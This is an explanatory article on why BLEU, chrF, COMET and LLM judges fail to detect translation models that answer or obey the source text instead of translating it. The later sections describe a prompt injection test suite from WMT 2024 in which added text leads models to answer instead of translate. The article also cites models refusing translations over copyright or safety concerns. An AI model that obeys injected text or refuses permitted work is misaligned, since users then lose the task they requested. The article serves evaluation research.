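# Why standard quality metrics miss instruction-following failures in text generation

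## How generated text is scored

Automatic metrics are programs that score machine-written text, such as translations or summaries, so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read every output. Suppose a user asks a language model to translate "What is the capital of Australia?" into German. A correct translation would be "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?", but the model replies "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra." The reply is true and written in good German, but it answers the question instead of translating it. This is a *wrong-task output*, an output that performs a task other than the one the user requested. How a metric scores the reply depends first on which texts the metric receives.

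The *source* is the input text, which is the English question here, the article in summarising, and the draft in rewriting. The *output* is the text the model wrote. The *reference* is a trusted output for the same source, usually written by a person, and many metrics compare the output with it. The *instruction* is the task given to the model, such as "translate this into German", and most metrics don't take it as input.

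References are produced in different ways. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports that professional translators wrote the references from scratch for that year's round of the yearly translation metrics competition at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. A year later, WMT (2026) switched to references made by correcting machine translations or by synthetic generation. A reference is only one of many acceptable outputs. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle et al., 2026), a review of 257 papers, notes that most datasets supply only one reference, so an equally good output in other words can score badly. "Wie lautet Australiens Hauptstadt?" is a fine translation of the question but shares only one word with the reference above, while the Canberra reply shares five of its six words with that reference, ignoring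 capitalization.

### Four kinds of score and their inputs

*Overlap metrics* measure how much the output and the reference have in common. BLEU, the traditional choice in translation, counts shared short runs of words, chrF counts shared short runs of characters, and ROUGE works similarly for summaries. None of these metrics uses the source, so replacing the question about Australia with an unrelated text would not change the score if the output and reference stayed the same.

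*Learned metrics* compute the score with a neural network. BERTScore and BLEURT compare the generated text with a reference, as BLEU does. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in their context, so a synonym can count as a near match. COMET also takes the source text as input and is trained to predict the rating a human would give.

*Reference-free metrics*, also known as quality estimation, receive only the source and the output, so they work on text that nobody has translated yet. COMETKiwi, a version of COMET without the reference, is the common example. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that such a metric cannot distinguish the right output language from a wrong one, because it has no reference and its input does not include the target language, which is about the most basic part of a translation instruction.

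An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an output or to choose between two. Its input is whatever the prompt writer includes, so it varies from one judge to another. In *Pterodactyl*, an entry in WMT's 2026 metrics competition, Garland and Berger (2026) ask OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate each translation without listing errors or justifying the score. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) use a judge called TransRubric, which receives the source, the output, the translation instruction and, where one exists, a reference. It then lists each fault with a severity and a type, and failure to follow the instruction is one of the types. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a judge that compares two candidate translations. Its prompt includes any task-specific instruction, along with a request to consider how faithfully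 each candidate follows it.

| Kind of score | Source | Output | Reference | Instruction | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap metric | no | yes | yes | no | BLEU, chrF, ROUGE |
| Learned metric with a reference and the source | yes | yes | yes | no | COMET |
| Learned metric with a reference only | no | yes | yes | no | BLEURT, BERTScore |
| Reference-free metric | yes | yes | no | no | COMETKiwi |
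| LLM judge | if in the prompt | yes | if in the prompt | if in the prompt | GEMBA, TransRubric |

Only the judge can receive the user's instruction. With the other kinds of scoring, the instruction affects the score only through the reference, which was written to fulfill the same request. This distinction is slightly less sharp than the table suggests, because a judge told only to rate "this German translation" still receives the task in outline, even without the user's wording.

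### The human ratings underneath

Learned metrics are trained mostly on human ratings, and researchers test all metrics by how well they agree with such ratings. In *direct assessment*, an annotator scores an output from 0 to 100. WMT began using a version of this in 2017 and has since replaced it with newer protocols, but Zouhar and colleagues note that direct assessment remains the largest source of training data for metrics.

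In *MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an annotator, usually an expert, marks each error in the text rather than rating the text as a whole. They give each error a category, such as fluency or punctuation, and label it minor or major. The score is the sum of the penalties, usually −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7.

Most recent WMT ratings come from a method in between, called error span annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors and their severity, but not their categories, and then set a slider between 0 and 100%. Lavie and colleagues list the anchors as 0% for "broken", 33% for "flawed", 66% for "good" and 100% for "perfect". In 2025 WMT used ESA for 14 of 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. For 2026 it moved to the protocol proposed in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), in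 which annotators see several translations of the same document at once. In the paper's trial, on English-to-Japanese translations from 12 models, this reduced both annotation time and the noise in the scores.

All of these protocols let annotators penalise the Canberra reply. An annotator who reads the source would presumably mark the whole sentence as a major error, or drag the slider close to "broken". Under the contrastive protocol, the fault would be easy to see because the neighbouring translations would all end in a question mark. A metric can learn to penalise such replies from these ratings only if the rated translations include some.

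Annotators and metrics both evaluate one *segment* at a time. A segment used to be a sentence, but at WMT it is now more often a paragraph. A *segment-level* score rates one output, while a *system-level* score covers a whole test set and is used to rank systems. The system-level score is usually the average of the segment scores, although BLEU pools its counts over the test set instead.

An average score can obscure rare faults. Suppose a translation system that averages 85 out of 100 on a test of 1,000 segments answers ten questions in the test instead of translating them. Even if the metric gives all ten a zero, the average drops by less than one point. That drop can still lower the system's rank, because scores can be very close. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, lists three rival systems within 0.2 points of one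 another. But nobody could tell from the average whether the drop came from ten answered questions or from slightly clumsier translations throughout.

### From translation engines to general-purpose models

BLEU dates from 2002, ROUGE from 2004 and chrF from 2015, and the translation systems of those years only translated. In *Bridging the Linguistic Divide*, Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2025) trace machine translation from hand-written rules, through statistical systems that learned from large bilingual collections, to neural networks. A user of any of these systems entered a sentence and got it back in the other language, and could give no instruction except perhaps the choice of language. Such a system might mangle the question about Australia, leave half of it in English or produce something fluent and unrelated, but it had never learned to answer questions. Summarisers worked the same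 way, turning an article into a summary. People designing metrics for these systems could therefore assume that the system had attempted a translation or summary, and had to measure how good it was.

COMET is newer, but COMET-22, still a standard baseline in 2026, was trained largely on ratings of translations submitted to WMT between 2017 and 2019.

Kocmi and colleagues write that translation has "almost fully transitioned" to large language models, which treat it as one more instruction to follow. A typical prompt in the survey by Gain and colleagues is "Please provide the German translation for these sentences:", followed directly by the source text in the same input. The same model can also answer questions, summarise and write code, and only the wording of the prompt determines which of these tasks it performs. When the source is itself a question or a command, the model could respond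 to either the source or the instruction to translate it.

Early on, models without instruction tuning (extra training on instructions paired with good responses) sometimes kept writing after they finished the translation. Developers tried discarding everything after the first line break, but Gain and colleagues describe this as unreliable. Fine-tuning generally reduces the problem. Lavie and colleagues give wordiness and the wrong output language as examples of problems that arrived with LLM translators.

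In its 2026 translation competition, WMT (2026) attached additional instructions to each sample. An instruction might supply a glossary, or require a formal voice, valid JSON or HTML, or the reproduction of spellings like "yuhuuuuuu". WMT counts a failure to follow an instruction as a translation error. Kocmi (2026), one of the organisers, told the conference mailing list that annotators would have the same instructions as the systems, and that systems which take no instructions could still compete easily. The instructions are conditions on how to translate, so breaking one is a *constraint violation* and not a wrong-task output. But the human scores now depend partly on instructions that BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi do not receive.

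### What people use in 2025 and 2026

Older metrics are still common in summarisation research. *References Matter* (2025) surveys summarisation papers from recent language-technology conferences and finds ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. When the papers use LLM judges, they do so without a reference in 66% of cases. Becker and colleagues counted metrics in papers on text generation more broadly, published from 2017 to 2023, and found BLEU in 69, ROUGE in 46 and BLEURT in only 4. Many less common metrics are also in use. *AutoMetrics* (2025) takes its starting list from a survey by Schmidtova and colleagues, who found 283 different automatic metrics in 110 papers from 2023.

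Translation has moved faster towards using LLM judges. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scorers, with baselines including BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, COMET-22 and COMETKiwi. The entries included MetricX-25, a learned metric from Google, and GEMBA-v2, the current version of a widely used set of prompts for LLM judges. The organisers also gave one standard prompt to 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3. By 2026, developers were reporting judge scores as their main results. *Hy-MT3* uses TransRubric as its main metric, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B as the judges, and GEMBA as a second metric. Kocmi and colleagues report GEMBA alongside xCOMET, a later metric related to COMET that also marks errors.

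Agreement with human ratings explains much of the shift toward LLM judges. *Hy-MT3* reports that on the 2026 WMT data, a plain Gemini 3.6 Flash judge reached an average agreement of 0.830, against 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.575 for COMETKiwi. The Tencent team concludes that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly beat the conventional metrics, but its own table doesn't fully support this, since a GEMBA variant running on the older Llama 3.3 70B got 0.697, below chrF. The choice of model evidently matters a lot, but the model need not be huge. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues find that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics do.

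WMT has become more cautious about automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked systems by metrics but included a warning that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. For 2026, WMT dropped the preliminary ranking and stopped using metrics to decide which systems receive human evaluation.

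Developers have also begun to train models on the scores. Kocmi and colleagues kept a translation in one of their synthetic training sets only if a GEMBA judge scored it above 70 out of 100. In a later stage, they used an LLM judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. That stage made the model worse in a few low-resource languages, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. Faults that a judge misses can therefore end up in the model trained on its scores.

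## The difference between the wrong task and the right task done badly

*Task fidelity* is whether an output is an attempt at the task the user asked for, however good or bad the attempt. A terrible translation has task fidelity and the Canberra reply does not. Evaluators more often discuss *fluency*, which is how natural the text reads, *adequacy*, which is how much of the source's meaning the output keeps, and factual correctness. They may also check whether the output meets conditions that the user attached to the task. Each of these can fail separately, as in these English-to-German examples:

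| Fault | Source | Output | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fluency | What is the capital of Australia? | Was sein die Hauptstadt von Australien? | The verb form is ungrammatical, but the meaning survives |
| Poor adequacy | What is the capital of Australia? | Was ist die größte Stadt Australiens? | It asks for the largest city |
| Factual error | The capital of Australia is Sydney. | Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Sydney. | The statement is false, but the translation is right |
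| Constraint violation | What is your name? (The user wants formal address.) | Wie heißt du? | "Du" is the informal "you" |
| Wrong task | What is the capital of Australia? | Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra. | It answers the question |

A fact check would wrongly reject the Sydney example, which is a good translation even though it contains a falsehood, and wrongly accept the Canberra reply, which is true but isn't a translation.

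Human ratings show that a translation can keep the meaning of its source without fully following an instruction. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, asked native speakers of five languages to give each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for meaning and one for how well it fitted an instruction about audience and tone. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.86), but they differed by more than 20 points for 12% of the translations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for fit, with the note "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

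Adequacy is harder to separate from task fidelity, because most wrong-task outputs also lose meaning. The Canberra reply, for example, keeps the topic but loses the question. Still, the wrong task can't be treated as the bottom of the adequacy scale, because a model that returns the English question unchanged keeps all of its meaning without translating it.

### Kinds of wrong-task output

The Canberra reply is one of several outputs in which the model *answers or obeys the source*. If the source were "Write a poem about the sea", the equivalent failure would be a poem. Some developers plainly expect this. *MDER-DR* (2026), which describes a question-answering system, includes a prompt for translating question-answer pairs. The prompt tells the model twice not to answer the question, the second time in capital letters.

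A model can also *copy the source*, in whole or in large part. In speech tasks, this means transcribing the audio instead of doing what the user asked. *MCIF* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded scientific talks, gives an example from the model GraniteSpeech. When asked "What are the main data sources for language models?", it transcribed the entire talk, from the speaker's "hi" to "thank you for your time".

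Translating into the wrong language, such as Russian when the user asked for Ukrainian, counts here as a wrong task rather than a constraint violation. The language pair determines which translation task the user has set, and someone who reads only Ukrainian can't use a Russian translation.

Sometimes the output is *fluent but unrelated text*. For another question in *MCIF*, about which model reached 82–87% accuracy, GraniteSpeech produced a run-on passage about the size of a dataset.

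A *refusal*, even a justified one, explains why the model won't do the task instead of doing it. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes Claude 3.5 Sonnet declining to translate a line of dialogue into German because the line might be under copyright, and offering a summary instead.

Finally, a model may *add commentary* around the result, such as notes, alternatives or an explanation of its reasoning. Whether the output then counts as the wrong task depends on what else it contains.

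### Borderline cases

When asked to translate "more miniature stuff" into German, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave both "Miniaturkram" and "Miniatursachen", with a note that "Miniaturkram" is more colloquial. Both are translations, so the model attempted the task. If the user had asked for the translation alone, the extra text would violate that instruction. Otherwise it is at worst clutter, and it may be what the user needs, since the phrase is only three words long and came with no context.

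That example also comes from Briakou and colleagues, who examined translations by eight general-purpose models into eight languages, collected for WMT's 2024 competition. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag refusals, multiple translations and added notes, and a manual check found about 90% of the flags correct. The models differed a great deal:

- GPT-4 and Aya 23 produced almost no flagged outputs.
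- Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the most, with a mix of refusals and commentary.
- Mistral Large produced a similar mix, but less of it.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also moderately verbose, mainly because it refused.
- Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and Phi-3 Medium had low rates that varied by language.

Claude tended to refuse over safety or copyright, while Gemini and Mistral tended to refuse sources such as web addresses, emoji or code. Commentary mostly appeared when the source was short and lacked context, and 83% of it consisted of alternative translations.

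These outputs affected the rankings. The researchers removed every source segment on which any of the models had been verbose, which was 5% to 13% of the segments depending on the language. This put Gemini in the top group for six of the eight languages under the learned metric MetricX-23, up from two. In the human MQM ratings for German, Gemini's average penalty fell from 2.20 points to 1.36. GPT-4's barely moved, from 1.58 to 1.59, so the removed segments probably weren't just harder to translate.

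Briakou and colleagues regard the penalties as unfair because neither the metrics nor the human protocol can give credit for useful alternatives. They also find them inconsistent, since annotators marked verbose outputs variously as additions, omissions or non-translations, and the penalties for these labels range from 5 to 25 points. The complaint about inconsistency is convincing, but the charge of unfairness is less so, because WMT's prompt included three worked examples, each a source and a bare translation, and the models could have followed that format. The paper also groups refusals with commentary, although a refusal leaves the user with no translation, while two options give the user a choice. Judged by task fidelity, only the refusal fails. Briakou and colleagues call refusal the most challenging case and leave its treatment open. For other verbose outputs, they found that asking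 for "the translation and nothing else" works quite well.

A translation can also be very bad and still be an attempt at the right task. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle implied and context-dependent meaning in four Indian languages. In one Malayalam item, the speaker is at the back gate of a station and tells a friend, "Don't come here; stay where you are, I'll come there." Qwen3-32B translated this as "Come here; you stand there, I will come there." COMET scored the translation 0.78, but the human rater gave it 1 out of 5, the score for a translation that loses the intended meaning completely.

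Most of the output corresponds to a part of the source, but the model has lost a negation and the detail about the back gate. This is a serious adequacy error, but the model still did the right task. Harm is therefore a poor guide to task fidelity, since the friend at the station may walk to the wrong place, whereas the Canberra reply would probably just annoy someone. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because a translation that keeps getting worse eventually becomes unrelated text. A workable test is whether a reader who knows both languages could still match parts of the output to parts of the source.

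Some instructions are ambiguous. "Give me this in German: What is the capital of Australia?" could be a request to translate the question or to answer it in German, so either reply would be a reasonable attempt. An output should count as faithful if it attempts any sensible reading of the instruction. A reply that names Canberra would not be faithful to "Translate this into German", because that instruction can't sensibly be read as a request for an answer.

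Uncertainty about *how* to translate is less of a problem, because a translator who guesses wrong has still translated the text. Merx and colleagues give the example of "Excuse me", which needs different translations depending on the speaker's intent and audience.

*OmniTag-LLM* (2026) contains a less clear-cut case. In an early version of its tests, the instruction to speech models was to transcribe recordings verbatim, but it didn't specify the output language. Some models often replied in English to speech in other languages. Calling these outputs wrong-task seems fair because an English version of a German sentence can't be verbatim, although the paper describes the models as free to answer in any language and the instruction didn't explicitly rule any out. Naming the output language in the instruction would have removed the ambiguity.

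### How often it happens

The available failure rates come from benchmarks, not logs of what users receive, and they depend heavily on the model. Merx and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 models translate 504 English passages into each of five languages, and used an LLM judge to flag any output that was in the wrong language or contained no translation. The smallest model (4 billion parameters) failed on 2.4% to 7.5% of passages, depending on the language. When the prompt also described the intended audience and tone, its failure rates rose to between 4.8% and 45.5%, with Javanese the worst. Most of the failures were in the wrong language, often Indonesian instead of Javanese, and some answered questions instead of translating them. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter models failed on less than 0.6% of passages with or without the extra description.

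Prompt wording also affects how often models do the wrong task. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) calls replies in the wrong language a common failure of LLM translators, and found that they became more frequent for every model and language pair when the prompt contained many spelling and other errors. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, began a comparison of 15 systems with a prompt from earlier research, but some models responded with explanatory text instead of translations. The researchers wrote two more prompts and used the one that gave the cleanest output for the rest of the study. This is sensible for comparing translation quality, but it means that published scores can come from prompts chosen to make wrong-task outputs rare, and ordinary users have not had the chance to select their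 prompts this way.

Speech models fail more often, at least in research systems. *SpeechMapper* (2026) connected Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, to speech input and asked it to translate English recordings from the European Parliament. With one training method, the output was in English for 17% of the recordings when the target was French, 32% for Spanish, 39% for German and 61% for Italian. Adding a second training objective brought all four below 1%. Most of the English outputs were presumably transcripts, but the language detector used for the count could not distinguish transcripts from other English text, such as a reply to the speaker.

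Models also make the reverse error, translating when they should transcribe. Under the ambiguous instruction in *OmniTag-LLM*, Nemotron-Omni-30B produced English for up to 46% of German and French clips, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 did so for 41% of Spanish ones. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni stayed at 3% or less under the same instruction. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemma model wrote Russian text for 19.2% of the English recordings in one dataset. The trigger was a mention of Saint Petersburg in passages the speakers read from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*.

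Most of these models are small or experimental, so the high figures shouldn't be applied to the leading commercial systems of late 2026. The results for the larger Gemma models suggest that the failure becomes rare in plain translation as models improve. Even so, a 0.5% rate would mean 5,000 wrong-task outputs per million requests.

### Ranking, level and diagnosis

When researchers write that a metric "penalises" a wrong-task output, they can mean any of the following:

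- *Ranking*: the metric scores the output below a correct output for the same source.
- *Level*: the score is low enough that someone using a fixed cut-off would reject the output.
- *Diagnosis*: the result identifies the fault as a wrong task.

Suppose a metric gives a correct translation of the Australia question 0.92, the Canberra reply 0.80 and a clumsy but usable translation 0.74. The metric correctly ranks the Canberra reply below the correct translation, but any cut-off that rejects the Canberra reply also rejects the usable translation. The score doesn't show what went wrong either, because a mistranslated word or a missing clause could equally produce a 0.80.

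Ranking is the easiest to satisfy because any difference in the right direction is enough. Level requires scores to mean roughly the same thing from one text to the next, and the *VakyArth* results show how far COMET can be from that. Across 416 translations, its scores had a strong rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings (1 would mean an identical order), though each language had only one rater. Yet COMET gave the reversed message at the station 0.78, which equals the average score of Command A, the second-strongest model in the test, and exceeds the 0.71 that the strongest, Gemma-4-31B, averaged on Tamil sentences with implied meanings. No single cut-off could remove the reversed message without also removing a large share of ordinary output from good models. A few such cases hardly affect a correlation over hundreds of translations, so a metric can agree well with people overall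 and still give a dangerous output a respectable score.

Researchers can correct the score level with a rule outside the metric. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 speech translation systems using reference-free metrics, and gave the worst possible score to any output that a language detector flagged as being in the wrong language. This rule also identifies the problem in those outputs, but it would not catch the Canberra reply, which is in good German.

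A score can be bad enough to reject a model without showing why the model failed. *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025) asked speech models for transcripts and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On recordings of questions, some models scored above 100%, which is possible when the output contains many extra words. The paper attributes most of the high error rates to models trying to answer the question instead of transcribing it, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the models couldn't understand speech. *Speech-IFEval* (2025) argues more broadly that speech benchmarks don't separate poor speech perception from failure to follow instructions. It instead tests whether models obey output requirements that don't depend on the content of the speech.

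Merx and colleagues came closer to diagnosing the failure by having their judge report a flag separate from its two scores, although the same flag covers both wrong-language outputs and missing translations. Knowing the fault let them target it by training the 4-billion-parameter model on translations from the 27-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's failure rate with audience instructions fell from 45.5% to 4.0% for Javanese and from 16.5% to zero for Ukrainian.

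## BLEU and chrF when a model answers instead of translating

BLEU counts the *n-grams*, or sequences of one to four words, that an output shares with the reference. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the matches, so an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. For example, clipping lowers p₁ for the output "die die die die die die" from 1 to 1/6 against the reference "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?", which contains "die" only once.

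The score combines the four precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of any output shorter than the reference. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. An output two-thirds as long as its reference loses about 39% of its score.

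### The Canberra reply beats a correct translation

The table compares two outputs with the reference "was ist die hauptstadt von australien". The first is the Canberra reply, "die hauptstadt von australien ist canberra". The second is a correct translation, "wie heißt australiens hauptstadt". All three are in lowercase and without punctuation.

| Length of sequence | Shared by the Canberra reply and the reference | Precision of the Canberra reply | Precision of the correct translation |
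|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | die, hauptstadt, von, australien, ist | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 words | die hauptstadt, hauptstadt von, von australien | 3/5 | 0/3 |
| 3 words | die hauptstadt von, hauptstadt von australien | 2/4 | 0/2 |
| 4 words | die hauptstadt von australien | 1/3 | 0/1 |

The Canberra reply's precisions multiply to 1/12, and the fourth root of 1/12 is about 0.54. The reply is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty. Its BLEU is therefore about 54, while the correct translation scores 0.

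The score is zero because BLEU takes a geometric mean of its precisions, and a single precision of zero makes the mean zero. The correct translation shares only "hauptstadt" with the reference, because BLEU treats "australiens" and "australien" as unrelated words. Even "Was ist Australiens Hauptstadt?", which is closer to the reference, scores 0 because no three-word sequence in it appears in the reference.

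Most software avoids a score of zero by *smoothing*, which replaces a zero count with a small positive value. Even with smoothing, the correct translation scores about 9 and the Canberra reply about 26 in SacreBLEU, the standard program for computing BLEU. These scores use its default settings, which apply smoothing and keep capitals and punctuation.

The reversal depends on the form of the answer. "Canberra" alone would score 0, since the word isn't in the reference. A copy of the English question would also score 0, because it shares no words with the German one. The full-sentence reply scores well because it restates the question as a statement, as full-sentence answers to short factual questions often do.

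chrF compares sequences of characters, from one to six characters long, and ignores spaces. It uses both precision and *recall*, the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. It averages each over the six lengths to get P and R, then combines them with extra weight on recall:

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

On the same two outputs, the Canberra reply has a P of 0.71 and an R of 0.83, for a chrF of about 81. The correct translation has a P of 0.61 and an R of 0.55, for a chrF of about 56. The correct translation now gets credit for "australiens", which differs from "australien" by one letter, but it still scores 25 points lower. A common variant, chrF++, adds sequences of one and two words.

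*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) reports a similar reversal in real experiments. The reference was "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A good translation, which had "films" for "movies" and ended in "for offensiveness", got a BLEU of 23. A failed one, which answered "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive", got 39. The formula above gives a much narrower gap, about 48 against 51 in lowercase and without punctuation, so the researchers probably used other settings. Either way, the answer scores higher because it ends with the same six words as the reference.

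### Longer texts and whole test sets

Short questions are close to a worst case for BLEU. A 40-word translation, by contrast, contains 37 four-word sequences, and a single match with the reference is enough to keep the score above zero. An answer to a long source also tends to repeat less of it. If the source is a three-paragraph email that ends in a question, a reply will share far fewer phrases with the reference than a competent translation will.

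Scoring a whole test set also helps. BLEU sums the matches and totals over all segments before dividing, so a correct translation with no four-word match adds no matches to p₄ but doesn't make the whole score zero. Across hundreds of segments, correct translations will usually share more with their references than answers do, and an occasional segment where an answer outscores a correct translation has little effect on the total. The drawback is that an occasional wrong-task output also has little effect, so the score can miss it.

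Even over a whole test set, a high score doesn't guarantee that a system translated anything. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) found that common metrics can give surprisingly high scores when the output is the same fixed sentence for every item in a test set.

### The WMT 2024 test suite

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) is the largest test of overlap metrics on this failure. Miceli-Barone and Sun gave the systems in WMT's 2024 translation competition questions to translate in 11 language pairs. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set that tests whether models answer factual questions truthfully. The systems translated them first on their own and then in five versions with added text that invites the model to answer. Security researchers call such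 text a *prompt injection*, meaning input that tries to make a model abandon its instructions.

In all versions, the correct response is to translate the whole input, including the added text. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the reference translations. This may have favoured GPT-4, one of the systems tested, since models from the same company may produce similar wording.

Miceli-Barone and Sun expected BLEU and chrF++ to miss some of the answers, so they added other measures:

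- *Final question mark*: the share of outputs that end in a question mark, with or without closing quotation marks. This measure comes from their earlier study.
- *BLEU win* and *chrF win*: the share of outputs that score higher against the reference translation than against a set of reference answers. The answers are in both English and the target language.
- *Language identification*: the share of outputs that a program called OpenLID recognises as being in the target language.
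- *Classification*: the shares of outputs that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labels as a translation, an answer or something else.

The table shows two of the paper's groups of systems: general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, and language models fine-tuned for translation. The "direct" version puts a short instruction to answer before the question. The "JSON" version imitates a structured data format, with a translation task followed by a question-answering task.

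| Systems | Version | BLEU | chrF++ | Labelled translation | Labelled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Plain questions | 43.7 | 64.6 | 92% | 6% |
| General-purpose | Direct | 17.5 | 37.9 | 48% | 46% |
| Translation-tuned | Plain questions | 50.0 | 68.6 | 93% | 6% |
| Translation-tuned | Direct | 26.4 | 53.2 | 65% | 26% |
| Translation-tuned | JSON | 17.2 | 28.1 | 76% | 10% |

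The general-purpose models' BLEU score fell from 43.7 to 17.5 as the share of answers rose from 6% to 46%. Answering does not account for all of the drop, because the direct version also has different references and an odder text to translate. The commercial online engines' score fell too, from 42.9 to 34.3, although the classifier labelled only 14% of their outputs as answers.

The translation-tuned models reached almost the same BLEU on the JSON version, 17.2, but with a very different mix of outputs. They translated 76% of the inputs and answered 10%. The two groups look about equally good on BLEU alone. chrF++ is more misleading here, because the group that answered nearly half the time scored almost ten points higher.

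The direct and JSON versions have different references, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. The JSON references keep some English field names, and a system can lose BLEU by mishandling the format while still translating the question. The comparison still illustrates the problem, because the translation-tuned models' BLEU fell by nine points from the direct version to the JSON version while the share of their outputs that were translations went up.

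### Two systems with the same references

The table below shows results for single language pairs. Within each pair, both systems had the same inputs and references, which avoids the problem of different references. IKUN is one of the translation-tuned systems.

| Language pair | System | BLEU, plain questions | BLEU, direct | chrF++, direct | Labelled answer, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | GPT-4 | 58.7 | 26.5 | 42.9 | 79% |
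| English–Russian | IKUN | 46.0 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 6% |
| English–German | GPT-4 | 70.2 | 43.8 | 61.0 | 20% |
| English–German | IKUN | 51.7 | 33.6 | 65.9 | 0.5% |

In Russian, GPT-4 answered about four-fifths of the questions instead of translating them, yet its BLEU score was still a point higher than that of IKUN, which answered 6%. GPT-4's score fell by 32 points and IKUN's by 21, but GPT-4 had started far enough ahead to stay slightly above it. In German, GPT-4 answered a fifth of the questions and kept a ten-point lead. BLEU combines how often a system translates with how closely its translations match the references, so a strong translator can produce many wrong-task outputs before it scores below a weaker one.

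The 79% may be too high, because two-thirds of GPT-4's Russian outputs ended in a question mark, which is unusual for an answer. Still, IKUN was far more faithful on the other measures too. For example, 90% of its outputs had a higher BLEU score against the reference translation than against the reference answers, compared with 39% of GPT-4's.

chrF++ puts IKUN first in both language pairs, although it had put GPT-4 first on the plain questions. This is probably because of its emphasis on recall. The references in the direct version contain the added text as well as the question, and an answer leaves most of that out. BLEU penalises omissions only through the brevity penalty, which depends on length alone. Two comparisons aren't enough to show that chrF++ is generally better at this, and it failed on the Canberra reply, where the answer covers nearly all of the reference.

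BLEU also depends heavily on the language of the answer. Claude 3 answered every English–Russian question in the direct version and got a BLEU of 0.03. Language identification recognised only 0.5% of its outputs as Russian, compared with 98% of GPT-4's, so Claude 3 presumably answered in English and matched almost nothing in the references. BLEU is therefore very good at catching answers in the wrong language but much weaker at catching answers in the requested language, which a reader skimming the outputs is also most likely to miss.

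Across all the systems, BLEU on plain questions explained only about 14% of the variation in the paper's combined measure of successful attacks.

### Errors in the additional measures

Miceli-Barone and Sun write that no single measure could always determine whether an output was a translation, an answer or something else, and that GPT-4 also made mistakes. Their results contain clear examples.

In the direct version of English–German, only 25% of the outputs from one online engine ended in a question mark. The classifier labelled 99.6% of them as translations, and their BLEU was 57, so the engine was almost certainly translating. The added text turns the question into part of a request, and a correct German translation of a request can end in a full stop.

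The classifier made the opposite mistake in a version that includes a worked example of a question and its answer. For English–Russian, another online engine reached a BLEU of 83, and all of its outputs were closer to the reference translation than to the reference answers. The classifier labelled none of them as translations and 78% as answers. A faithful translation of that input contains an answered question, which probably caused the error. The paper concludes from the high answer counts that this version and a similar one steer systems toward answering. That conclusion looks doubtful because engines with near-perfect overlap scores also have high answer counts.

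BLEU win is unreliable for Japanese and Chinese, which don't put spaces between words. For plain questions from English into Japanese, 94% of one system's outputs were labelled as translations, but its BLEU was 0.4 and its BLEU win rate was 0.1%. Presumably the software split the text at spaces and treated whole sentences as single words. The same system's chrF win rate, which is based mainly on characters, was 83%.

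The 6% of "answers" to plain questions is suspicious for similar reasons. Nothing in these inputs invites an answer, and the rate is nearly the same for every group, including the online engines (7%). It also varies widely by language pair. It is close to zero for almost every system in English–German but between 27% and 42% for nearly all of them in Japanese–Chinese, even though at least 99% of the online engines' outputs in that pair end in a question mark. Japanese–Chinese alone accounts for about half of the general-purpose models' 6%. Most of those labels are probably classifier errors.

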